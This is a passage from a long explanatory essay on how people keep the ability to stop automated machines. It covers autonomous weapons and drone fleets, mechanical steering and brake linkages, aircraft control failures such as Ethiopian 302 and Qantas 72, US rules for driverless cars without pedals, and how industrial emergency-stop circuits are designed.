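People prevented neither shootdown, and in the second a person's own action triggered the launch. Scharre argues that the operators could still prevent further shootdowns because they were beside the system. Once they saw that something was wrong, they regained control and halted it. Their commands ran through cables, which a jammer cannot block, and if those failed they could disable the machine by hand. A supervisor at a distance has to rely on software, and the fault or hacker that makes the weapon misfire may also block the command to stop.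 Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* makes the same objection to software "kill switches", which are stop commands sent over a data link and work only while the link is up and the weapon still responds to commands.

A malfunctioning weapon that nobody can reach or command could go on attacking until its ammunition was gone. The number of wrong shots is then roughly

n = min(M, r × T),

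where M is the number of shots in the magazine, r is the rate at which the weapon fires and T is the time until somebody stops it. Ammunition matters only if people are slow enough for r × T to exceed M. A Patriot launcher holds four of the larger missiles, so a battery with six launchers could fire 24 of them. It fires seldom, and a crew beside it can step in after the first mistake. The Droid fires so fast that it would be empty after 33 seconds, long before a crew 4 km away could walk over and unplug it. For a gun like that, being within reach means standing next to it, and the whole purpose of the Droid is that nobody has to.

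The Patriot that goes on firing is hypothetical. According to Scharre, the interference behind the F/A-18 shootdown was rare and probably would not have recurred, but the mistake involving the Tornado was more likely to happen again. The day after that mistake, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in that war among 60 Patriot batteries, so even a very small chance of error per encounter could have caused many more deaths. The operators' ability to switch the system off seems to have saved lives, though nobody can say how many.

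### Weapons that are their own ammunition

A one-way attack drone destroys itself when its warhead strikes, so it has only one shot (M = 1). Scharre's example is the Harpy, which can circle for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into the first one it finds. Compared one machine to one machine, a disposable drone is safer than a reusable drone with several missiles. A faulty Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, while a reusable drone with the same fault could hit several, then fly home for more missiles if somebody there reloaded it.

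The picture changes with a large fleet. Suppose N machines carry m shots each, and people reload each of them k times. The fleet can then fire

N × m × (k + 1)

shots. A hundred reusable drones with four missiles each can fire 400 times, and then every further shot depends on a ground crew. Crews that refuse to reload hold the total at 400. With one-way drones, m is 1 and k is 0, so the total is simply N. There is no second load to withhold. Upkeep mostly drops out as well, since a machine that flies once needs one charge and no repairs.

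The remaining limit is the number of drones that factories have built and people have placed within reach of a launcher. Ukraine alone builds millions of small attack drones each year. People can still lock the store or decline to launch, but the supply limit cannot stop drones already in the air. Scharre notes that operators may be unable to recall Harpies in flight. Identical machines also tend to share faults, so a targeting error in one is probably present in all of them, and ten thousand launched drones could each make the same mistake.

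Ground robots are also used as one-way weapons. In January 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot carrying 12 anti-tank mines into a building where Russian soldiers were sheltering, according to the Lowy Institute. A mine of that type holds about 7 kg of explosive. In November, Russian sources reported an attack near the town of Lyman by 28 armed robots with no soldiers accompanying them. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others were themselves bombs, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones stopped the attack, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe doubts that the defeat will matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed.

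### Robots that bring the supplies

A reusable robot still needs ammunition brought to it, but that may not keep people in charge, because other robots can do the carrying. In Ukraine they already do much of it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* cites a Defence Ministry count of 25,143 ground robot missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January. In October robots carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

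Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots carried 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Much of the load is food, water and ammunition for soldiers in trenches, so these figures mainly show robots supplying people. Robots that supply other robots are much rarer. The Droid, for example, had to drive back to its crew for cartridges. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat put an armed ground robot ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, which the brigade involved believes was a first, but the robot's gun was already loaded when it arrived.

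People have mostly moved back along the supply line. Trucks still bring goods to distribution points in the rear, where crews shift them to smaller vehicles. The robots cover the last and most dangerous stretch, from the farthest point an ordinary vehicle can reach to the front positions. People still load and repair the robots. They generally steer them too, although that is beginning to change. In October a Ukrainian regiment sent a robot on a 19 km supply run in the Kharkiv sector with AI driving, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

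Loading ammunition may not stay a human job. Tanks have had automatic loaders for decades. The carousel in a Russian T-72 feeds 22 rounds to the gun, but the crew has to refill it by hand. Factory humanoids already change their own batteries, and a box of linked cartridges is not obviously harder to handle than a battery pack. Clearing a jam, replacing a worn barrel or mending a broken track in the mud takes more judgement and dexterity, so people will probably keep doing repairs for longer.

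Manufacturing matters most, because armies lose robots so quickly at the front. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions the machines fail to arrive four times out of five. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh brought him out. An army that loses machines like this depends at least as much on its factories, which people run, as on its depots.

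But closing a factory stops robots only slowly. Poritskyi expected the army to take three to four months after DevDroid delivered its machines to get them from warehouses to the units. A fleet could keep running on that stock for some time, and on its stored ammunition for perhaps longer.

The people who supply these robots also have little practice in refusing. Everyone who loads a Ukrainian robot wants it to work, so the mission counts are good evidence that robots need people, but not that those people would ever refuse them. A loader at a depot fills a request from a distant command post. The loader may not know what the ammunition is for, and may learn that something has gone wrong only after the robot has left with another 300 rounds.

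## What does a mechanical linkage guarantee, and what is lost without one?

Withholding charge or ammunition usually takes hours to stop a machine, but a driver can turn a steering wheel or press a brake pedal in about a second. In most cars, metal parts and hydraulic fluid carry the driver's force to the wheels even if every computer on board has crashed.

### From the driver's hands and feet to the wheels

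The steering wheel turns a shaft called the steering column. At the bottom of the shaft, a small gear (the pinion) meshes with the teeth of a long bar (the rack) that lies across the car between the front wheels. As the pinion turns, the rack slides left or right. A rod at each end of the rack pushes or pulls an arm on the front wheel's mounting, and the front wheel pivots.

The force on the rack is the torque on the column divided by the radius of the pinion:

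F = T / r.

Suppose a driver pushes with one hand and pulls with the other on a steering wheel 38 cm across, applying 26 newtons with each. This produces about 10 newton-metres of torque, which a pinion with an 8 mm radius converts to 1,250 newtons on the rack. That is generally enough to steer a moving car. Parking takes several times as much force, so almost every modern car has an electric motor that adds to the driver's effort. Under UN Regulation 79, the international steering rule, the maximum force a driver may need to apply at the rim of a passenger car's wheel rises from 150 to 300 newtons when the power assistance fails.

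A hydraulic brake uses fluid in place of a shaft. The pedal is a lever that pushes a piston into a small fluid-filled cylinder, the master cylinder. Pipes carry the pressure to larger pistons, which squeeze brake pads against a disc on each wheel. The clamping force is

F_clamp = F_pedal × R × (A_wheel / A_master),

where R is the leverage of the pedal and the two areas are those of the pistons. With a leverage of 4, a master piston of 4 cm² and a wheel piston of 25 cm², a 200-newton push on the pedal clamps the disc with 5,000 newtons. A booster normally multiplies the push several times over, but the fluid path works without it. Under the US brake standard, a car with a dead booster must still stop from 100 km/h within 168 metres, with no more than 500 newtons on the pedal. The limit with working brakes is 70 metres. Cars also have two separate fluid circuits, so a leak in one leaves the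 other working.

A driver can therefore steer and brake after the computer fails. It is harder to resist a running computer that gives the wrong command. The shaft ensures that the driver's force reaches the rack, but the assistance motor acts on the same rack and, in a heavy car, can overpower any driver. So carmakers limit how hard functions such as lane keeping may pull, and add monitoring circuits that cut off a malfunctioning motor.

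The brakes have a similar weakness. Anti-lock brakes use electrically operated valves to release pressure from a wheel that is about to skid. Springs return the valves to their ordinary braking position when the power is off, so an anti-lock computer that shuts down does little harm. But a computer that keeps commanding the valves to release pressure can prevent the car from braking properly. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet and disabled its brakes at low speed, although the pedal had a hydraulic connection to the wheels. The pedal also only lets the driver add braking. If software brakes hard in fast traffic, the driver has no pedal that mechanically releases the brakes.

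### What duplication protects against

In a steer-by-wire car, sensors read the angle of the steering wheel and a computer controls a motor on the steering rack. A second motor pushes back on the steering wheel so that the driver can feel the road. Infiniti's Q50, which went on sale in 2013, kept a steering column with a clutch that stayed open in normal driving and closed to reconnect the shaft if the electronics failed. Tesla's Cybertruck has no shaft between the steering wheel and the rack.

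Brake-by-wire comes in two main forms. In an electrohydraulic system, the pedal presses against a spring or fluid chamber that imitates the feel of a brake, while a motor builds the braking pressure. If the power fails, valves open automatically and connect the pedal to the wheels through the fluid. A fully electric system has a motor at each wheel and no fluid, so the pedal can only send a signal.

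Without a linkage, the electronics have to be fail-operational (able to keep working after a fault). Designers therefore duplicate the whole chain, with two or three angle sensors, two computers, two sets of motor windings and two power supplies. They also have to decide what happens when the copies disagree. If two sensors read 10 and 47 degrees, one is wrong, but the computer can't determine which. With a third sensor reading 11 degrees, it can take the middle value and ignore the 47. Computers often work in pairs that check each other. If the two disagree, that pair shuts itself off and a second pair takes over.

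This works very well against random faults. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, a probability p of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with a probability of p², or 10⁻¹⁰. But some causes, such as a flooded compartment or a bad batch of chips, disable both at once. Engineers write the share of failures with a common cause as β, which gives

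P ≈ (1 − β)² p² + β p.

If only 2% of failures have a common cause, P rises 2,000-fold, to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The strictest target for random hardware failures in the car safety standard ISO 26262 is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

For a software error, β is close to 1. Two computers that run the same program on the same inputs make the same mistake at the same moment, so comparing their outputs does not reveal it. Aircraft makers therefore often have separate teams write different programs for the same job, but this helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

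Duplication doesn't protect against a hostile command either. If an attacker sends a valid instruction to turn left, all the healthy channels carry it out.

| Design | One broken part | Software error in every channel | Hostile command the computers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column with power assistance | Driver steers with more effort | Driver can steer if the motor pushes less hard | Same |
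| Steer-by-wire, duplicated, same software | A healthy channel steers | No protection | No protection |
| Steer-by-wire, duplicated, different software | A healthy channel steers | Partial protection | Partial, if the attacker must break each version |
| Brake-by-wire with hydraulic fallback | Driver brakes through the fluid | Works only if the valves lose power or the computers release them | Same |

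The hydraulic fallback in the last row may not be independent of software, which may be holding its valves shut. To be sure that the pedal can work the brakes, the driver needs a way to cut power to those valves.

### The trim wheel on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Boeing 737 MAX had a switch that cut the software off from the motor and a mechanical linkage that could do the motor's job instead. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 tried both on 10 March 2019, but the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

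The linkage moves the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail. Tilting it balances the aircraft so the pilots don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. An electric motor turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer, and the pilots command the motor with thumb switches. They can also turn the screw by hand, using a wheel beside their knees that steel cables connect to the screw. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor.

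A program called MCAS could also command the motor. It tilted the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer, but Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS.

According to reports by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, while the right showed about 15. MCAS then ran the motor for nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the trim scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain moved it back slightly with the thumb switches, MCAS moved it down to 0.4, and the captain brought it back up to 2.3. The first officer then suggested the cutout switches, and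 the crew used them. MCAS sent another nose-down command, but the stabilizer did not move.

The stop worked about two minutes into the flight, but it left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, half its setting when the trouble began. Both pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. About a minute later, the captain told the first officer to try the wheel, who replied within seconds that it was not working.

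The cables were probably intact. With the stabilizer pushing the nose down and the pilots pulling it up, air pressed hard on the tail and loaded the screw that the wheel had to turn. For a given position of the tail, that load grows with the dynamic pressure,

q = ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the captain's airspeed rose from 305 to 340 knots. At 340 knots the load is 2.2 times what it would be at 230. Boeing's training manual warned that turning the wheel might take both pilots and that, in extreme cases, they might first have to relieve the load. That means easing off the pull and letting the nose drop for a moment, which is a frightening thing to do a few thousand feet above the ground.

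After two and a half minutes of pulling, the crew seem to have switched the motor back on. Two brief presses of the thumb switches moved the stabilizer from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later MCAS drove it down to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

The pull on the column was also near or beyond what people can manage. US certification rules allow a short two-handed pull of at most 75 pounds (334 newtons). Indonesia's investigators reported that the pull exceeded 100 pounds in the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which involved the same program and killed 189 people.

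Boeing had made the manual wheel more important by changing the cutout switches. On the previous generation of 737, one switch cut off automatic trimming and the other cut off the pilots' thumb switches. On the MAX, either one disconnected the motor entirely. A crew that cut off the software therefore also lost the strongest means of reversing its trim changes. European regulators had noticed during certification that the thumb switches could not fully trim the aircraft in some high-speed conditions, and they accepted the design partly because pilots could do so with the wheel.

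Investigators disagree about how much blame the crew deserve. The Ethiopian final report attributes the crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the report said too little about how the crew flew the aircraft, including the high thrust they left set. Both positions are consistent with the physics, since MCAS moved the tail to the wrong position and the aircraft's speed made it too hard to move back. The wheel could work in better conditions. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft used the cutout switches, turned the wheel by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely in Jakarta.

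Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and stay within limits that pilots could always counter with the column alone. That last change protects people better than instructing pilots to turn the trim wheel faster.

### When software overruled the pilots of Qantas flight 72

An Airbus A330 has no cables between the pilot's sidestick and the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The stick sends signals to flight control computers, which can block a manoeuvre that would stall the aircraft. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when it abruptly pitched down. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It fell 650 feet before it recovered. A second, smaller dive followed within minutes. At least 110 passengers and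 nine crew members were injured, many of them when they hit the ceiling.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to a fault that duplication should have contained. One of the aircraft's three air data units began to send false spikes in the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight control computers compared the values from all three units. When one value jumped, they used the last good reading for 1.2 seconds and then accepted new data again, so a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended got through. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. All three main computers used the same method, so none could have caught the error.

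A cable to the elevators might have helped the captain resist the dive, but it probably would not have prevented most of the injuries, because the first dive threw people out of their seats before anyone could react. The protection that caused the dive exists because pilots sometimes stall aircraft. The bureau found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

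The best remedy turned out to be switching off the faulty air data unit, and Airbus told crews to do this as soon as the fault appeared. In December 2008 the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the unit, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then corrected the method itself.

### Taking the brake pedal out of the car

Most driverless taxis are still ordinary cars with extra equipment. Waymo, the largest US operator, keeps the steering wheel and pedals. Vehicles designed without them conflict with federal rules written when every car had a driver. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) quotes the brake rule, under which the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control".

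On 26 June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that no person will ever drive. Shete (2026), in *How NHTSA’s FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation*, describes this as the end of a 31-year-old assumption that every light vehicle has a pedal. Automated vehicles that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing rules, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

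NHTSA's proposed brake standards would keep the required stopping distances but change the point from which testers measure them. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, explains that testers now measure from the moment a foot presses the pedal. In a vehicle without a pedal, they would measure from the moment the automated driving system (ADS) transmits its electronic brake command. The test would therefore show that the brakes respond to the command, but not that the ADS sends it when it should. NHTSA intends to cover that in separate requirements, which it is still developing.

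Two requirements affect how far a stop would depend on the software. First, systems on board the vehicle must control the braking. A vehicle that could brake only on a signal from outside would not qualify, which makes sense because radio links fail. Second, Crowell reports that the parking brake must still hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope, and that only mechanical means may keep it engaged. A parked vehicle that loses all power will therefore stay where it is. But the ADS decides when to apply the parking brake, so the mechanical part can hold the vehicle after the software has stopped it but cannot begin the stop.

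The blogger who quotes the old rule also wanted cybersecurity requirements, because electronic controls matter more in such vehicles, but did not expect any. The wish is reasonable, because a foot on a pedal was one of the few inputs an attacker could not send over a network.

NHTSA (2026) extended the comment deadline from 27 July to 26 August 2026. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December, so the pedal requirement still applies to anyone without an exemption.

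### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, has a robotaxi with two benches that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. The company at first certified that the vehicle met every federal standard. NHTSA inspected two of them and in December 2024 listed multiple apparent violations. Zoox then applied for permission to run the robotaxis as a demonstration. The agency granted it in August 2025 on condition that the company remove or cover any claim of full compliance.

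Under that first permission, NHTSA (2025) allowed the vehicles to operate only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Field staff had to be available to go to any vehicle, with a means of taking control and moving it to a safe place. Zoox also had to report every loss of contact with its operations centre lasting more than 15 seconds. At first it could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time, and it could not charge fares.

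On 30 July 2026 the agency went further and approved commercial service. Zoox had petitioned to build up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period (Federal Register, 2026), and the agency agreed. The grant notice (NHTSA, 2026) exempts the vehicle from parts of eight safety standards, including the one on brakes, until 31 July 2028. The exemption is subject to "Operational Authorizations", which are operating terms that the agency can change as the technology develops.

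The law firm summary Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists the main conditions:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Zoox must report crashes within set deadlines, and send monthly reports on events such as ADS disengagements and lane departures.
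- The agency may modify, suspend or revoke the authorization, and may order every vehicle to cease operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

Carrier Management (2026) reports that all the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public.

Baker Donelson calls the power to halt the fleet a "kill switch", but it is a legal power over a company rather than a button that opens a circuit. When an official gives the order, Zoox has to carry it out, presumably by sending a command over the mobile network to the software in each vehicle. This process suits faults that people discover over days, such as poor handling of a certain kind of junction. Zoox has already had to issue a software recall over how its vehicles navigate in heavy smoke, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. But if the software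 stopped accepting commands, Zoox could not carry out the order this way.

Zoox can still stop a vehicle without relying on its software, though more slowly, by refusing to recharge it at the depots Zoox runs. In a letter to the regulator, Zoox argued that because it owns, maintains and dispatches all its vehicles, it could resolve any safety concern "swiftly and completely". "Swiftly" may be optimistic if a vehicle isn't responding to commands. The transport unions' federation TTD (2026), which opposed the exemption, asked the regulator at least to require that Zoox keep operational control of its vehicles at all times. A remote assistant comes close to providing that control only while the data link and the vehicle's own computers are working.

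### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla chose not to wait for an exemption. Its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. A day later, the regulator said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Tesla maintains that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the car (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*).

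The regulator sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab. Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how a passenger, a police officer or a Tesla employee would stop the car if its software did not. The history of similar vehicles doesn't favour Tesla's claim that the car meets federal standards. Zoox also certified its own vehicle but later asked for an exemption. Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle and never received it. InsideEVs thinks Tesla would need an exemption too.

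### Who would use the controls?

The argument for removing the pedal is that only passengers would be within reach of it, and Crowell notes that somebody could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the ADS. A child who stamps on the brake on a fast road could cause a rear-end crash, and a drunk passenger who grabs a steering wheel could cause a worse one. The controls would also help less than they seem to, because a passenger who is reading a phone, possibly facing backwards, has little chance of noticing that the car is about to hit something. Even the pilots of flight 302, who were trained, alert and seated at their controls, could not save the aircraft with their mechanical linkage.

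The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing and traffic enforcement officials, supports keeping manual controls. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), it argues that firefighters and police officers have always relied on these controls to handle vehicles in an emergency, especially when a vehicle no longer works. In July 2026, the regulator itself warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*. Some had driven into active emergency scenes and others had blocked ambulances. A parking brake that holds without power makes the problem worse when a vehicle is disabled, because a crew cannot simply push the vehicle aside.

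These two arguments mostly apply at different times, since the danger from passengers arises at speed, while responders usually need to move a vehicle that is standing still. A brake release and a simple steering control behind a locked panel, usable only when the vehicle has stopped, would give responders much of what they need without giving passengers a pedal. The August 2025 terms already required Zoox's vehicles to allow movement in manual mode, but they provided this control for the company's own field staff, who must first travel to the vehicle.

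Such a panel would not help a passenger in a moving vehicle whose software has malfunctioned. Under the proposal, a manufacturer might give passengers a control that signals the vehicle to stop, but it would be separate from the service and parking brakes. AAMVA quotes the regulator as "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should direct such a vehicle to stop or how the ADS should respond. A manufacturer could therefore fit a button that only sends the ADS a request, and if the ADS software were faulty, the vehicle might not stop.

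## How does an emergency stop bypass the software?

The red emergency stop button on an industrial machine cuts power to the motors without going through the main computer, so the computer cannot prevent the stop. A passenger's stop request, by contrast, works only if the driving software acts on it.

### From the button to the motor

A typical emergency stop button contains two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Until somebody presses the button, both contacts are closed and a small current, usually at 24 volts, flows through each circuit. Pressing the button makes a plunger push the contacts apart directly, without relying on a spring, so it can separate contacts that have stuck together. A latch then holds the button down.

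The two circuits lead to a safety relay, which lets power reach the motors only while current arrives through both. A broken wire therefore stops the machine just as pressing the button does, and somebody investigates. If pressing the button instead sent a current, a broken wire could disable the button for years while the machine kept running.

Short circuits are harder to deal with because a crushed cable may let current flow around one of the contacts even when the button is down. The other channel still opens and stops the machine, and because only one channel opened, the relay will not reset until somebody repairs the fault. The relay also sends brief test pulses down the two channels at different moments, so a pulse on the wrong channel shows that the wires are touching.

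The relay's outputs control two contactors, heavy-duty switches wired in series in the motors' power line. Current through a coil holds each contactor closed, and a spring opens it when the current stops. If the contacts of one contactor weld together, the other still breaks the line. Each contactor also has a small extra contact joined to the main ones by a rigid bar. If the main contacts weld, the extra contact cannot return to its resting position, which blocks the next start.

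The main computer may receive a copy of the button's state for its log, and it can often switch the motors off too, but it has no wiring that can hold the contactors closed.

Many motor drives use a function called safe torque off instead of contactors. To turn a motor, a drive's transistors must switch the battery's current on and off in a precise sequence, thousands of times a second. Safe torque off blocks the pulses that operate the transistors, again through two channels. The software can keep sending commands, but the drive can't turn them into a rotating magnetic field. Even if two transistors fail and conduct permanently, the motor can at most jerk through part of a turn. The battery stays connected, so a technician must still isolate it before touching the wiring.

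### Why the circuit checks itself

A second channel helps little if the first can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose each channel has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing with the power on. After 20 years without checks, each has a 16% chance of having failed, and the chance that both have is 2.6%. If the circuit tests itself daily and any fault blocks the next start, the emergency stop fails only if both channels fail on the same day. The chance of that within 20 years is about four in a million, excluding causes that disable both at once.

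ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety controls on machinery, rates them by performance level, which corresponds to the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that would leave the machine running when somebody pressed the button.

| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, running nonstop |
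|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These are long times for one machine, but a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. A thousand robots running nonstop total 8.8 million hours a year, so at level d, between one and nine of them would develop a dangerous failure in that time. Such a failure could hurt someone only if an emergency occurred before somebody found the fault.

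*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked example by Siemens engineers, based on a reference design for an emergency stop rated at level e. The button and its contacts contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and the electronics that read the button and trigger the stop contribute 5 × 10⁻⁹. Two monitored contactors complete the chain. The method assumes that checks catch at least 99% of dangerous failures and, in one version of the calculation, that 10% of failures have a common cause.

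An emergency stop can also use a safety PLC, an industrial computer built to detect its own faults, in place of a safety relay. Unlike a plain relay, the PLC has a program that could be replaced. The stop is still independent as long as the software it has to overrule can't alter that program. In 2017 attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and loaded malicious code, known as Triton, into its safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch to block such changes, but staff had left the switches in the programming position. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, which is how the operators learned of the attack.

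A performance level does not cover this kind of tampering. Someone can bridge the contacts of a level e button with a short wire in a minute without changing the button's calculated failure rate.

### What the emergency stop standard requires

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. While the stop is active, no start command may affect the stopped operations. The machine must halt without creating additional hazards, and a person must not have to think through the consequences before pressing the button.

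To reset an emergency stop, somebody must deliberately release the button that triggered it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, which requires a separate start command. Otherwise, a person who twists the button loose could send a robot into a colleague who is still freeing a jammed box.

The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup that must not replace guards or other safety functions. It doesn't apply to hand-held or hand-operated machines, or to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An emergency stop also doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, so a technician who climbs into a machine needs to lock the power off rather than rely on the stop button.

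### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the actuators at once. It suits machines that come to rest quickly on their own or have spring-applied brakes, like the delivery robot Laura. Safe torque off is a category 0 stop.
- **Category 1** uses the powered motors to bring the machine to a halt, then removes the power. It suits machines that would otherwise coast, such as a heavy spinning drum, or a fast robot arm that could drop or throw its load.
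- **Category 2** halts the machine but leaves the power on. It suits ordinary pauses, for example when an arm holds a part in place while a person walks past.

Only stop categories 0 and 1 may serve as an emergency stop, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment, according to a drive manual from JVL, a Danish motor maker. Category 2 is unsuitable because a fault could set the motors moving again.

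A Category 1 stop usually halts a machine sooner, but it depends on ordinary control for a short time. With ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the motors brake the arm for about one second before losing power, according to the *Product manual*. Schneider Electric warns users of its drives that the braking phase of such a stop is not a safety function, so the timer guarantees only that the power will go off.

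### How far the machine travels

Pressing the button starts a delay, while signals pass through the circuit and the brakes engage, and only then does the machine slow down. If v is its speed, t the delay and a the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a.

A robot moving at 2 m/s, with a half-second delay before braking at 2 m/s², travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before it starts to slow and 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. It stops 2 metres from where it was when somebody pressed the button. At 4 m/s it would need 6 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

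The person may also be walking towards the robot, which takes 1.5 seconds to stop. ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices, assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so the person covers another 2.4 metres in that time. The person and the robot need to be at least 4.4 metres apart when the stop begins, and farther apart if somebody first has to notice the danger and reach for a button. This is why factories rely mainly on fences and light curtains, which are rows of beams that trigger a stop as soon as a person breaks one.

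The same formula shows how much farther a robot can travel if its software fails during a category 1 stop. Suppose the robot's power goes off one second after the half-second delay. If the software works correctly, the robot stops within the usual 2 metres. If a fault makes it accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, it covers 3 metres during that second and reaches 4 m/s. Spring brakes then need another 4 metres to stop it. Including the 1 metre travelled during the delay, the total is 8 metres, four times the normal distance. Some drives reduce this risk by monitoring the speed and cutting the power early if it isn't falling.

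### Stopping without a wire

A person cannot easily press a button on a moving robot, and a cable to a handheld button would get in the way. Wireless stops solve this with a transmitter that regularly sends a "keep running" message until somebody presses the button. If the receiver gets no valid message before a timer expires, it halts the machine. A dead transmitter battery or a jammer also halts the machine, so an attacker cannot use a jammer to keep it running.

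Ding and colleagues use one such system, PROFIsafe, which numbers each message and adds a checksum. The receiver rejects messages that arrive late, damaged or out of order. Because the safety-rated devices at each end do all the checking, the messages can travel over an ordinary, uncertified wireless network.

A wireless emergency stop that halts the machine when messages stop arriving can also trigger false stops. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and the machine halts if four in a row go missing, which takes 0.2 seconds. If 1% of messages are lost at random, the machine stops for no reason about once in 1,400 hours. If 10% are lost, it does so six or seven times an hour. Waiting for eight missing messages would reduce that to about once in 1,500 hours, but a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 40 centimetres farther in a real emergency. Radio losses also tend to come in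 bursts, for example when a robot passes behind a steel rack, so false stops are more frequent in practice than calculated here.

For most factory machines, a false stop wastes a few minutes, but it could make an early version of the warehouse humanoid Digit fall over. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the safety controller was separate from the robot, which fell when communication between the two failed. A delivery van or a drone many kilometres from its operator has a similar problem, because it may lose the signal where it cannot stop safely.

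### When cutting the power causes the accident

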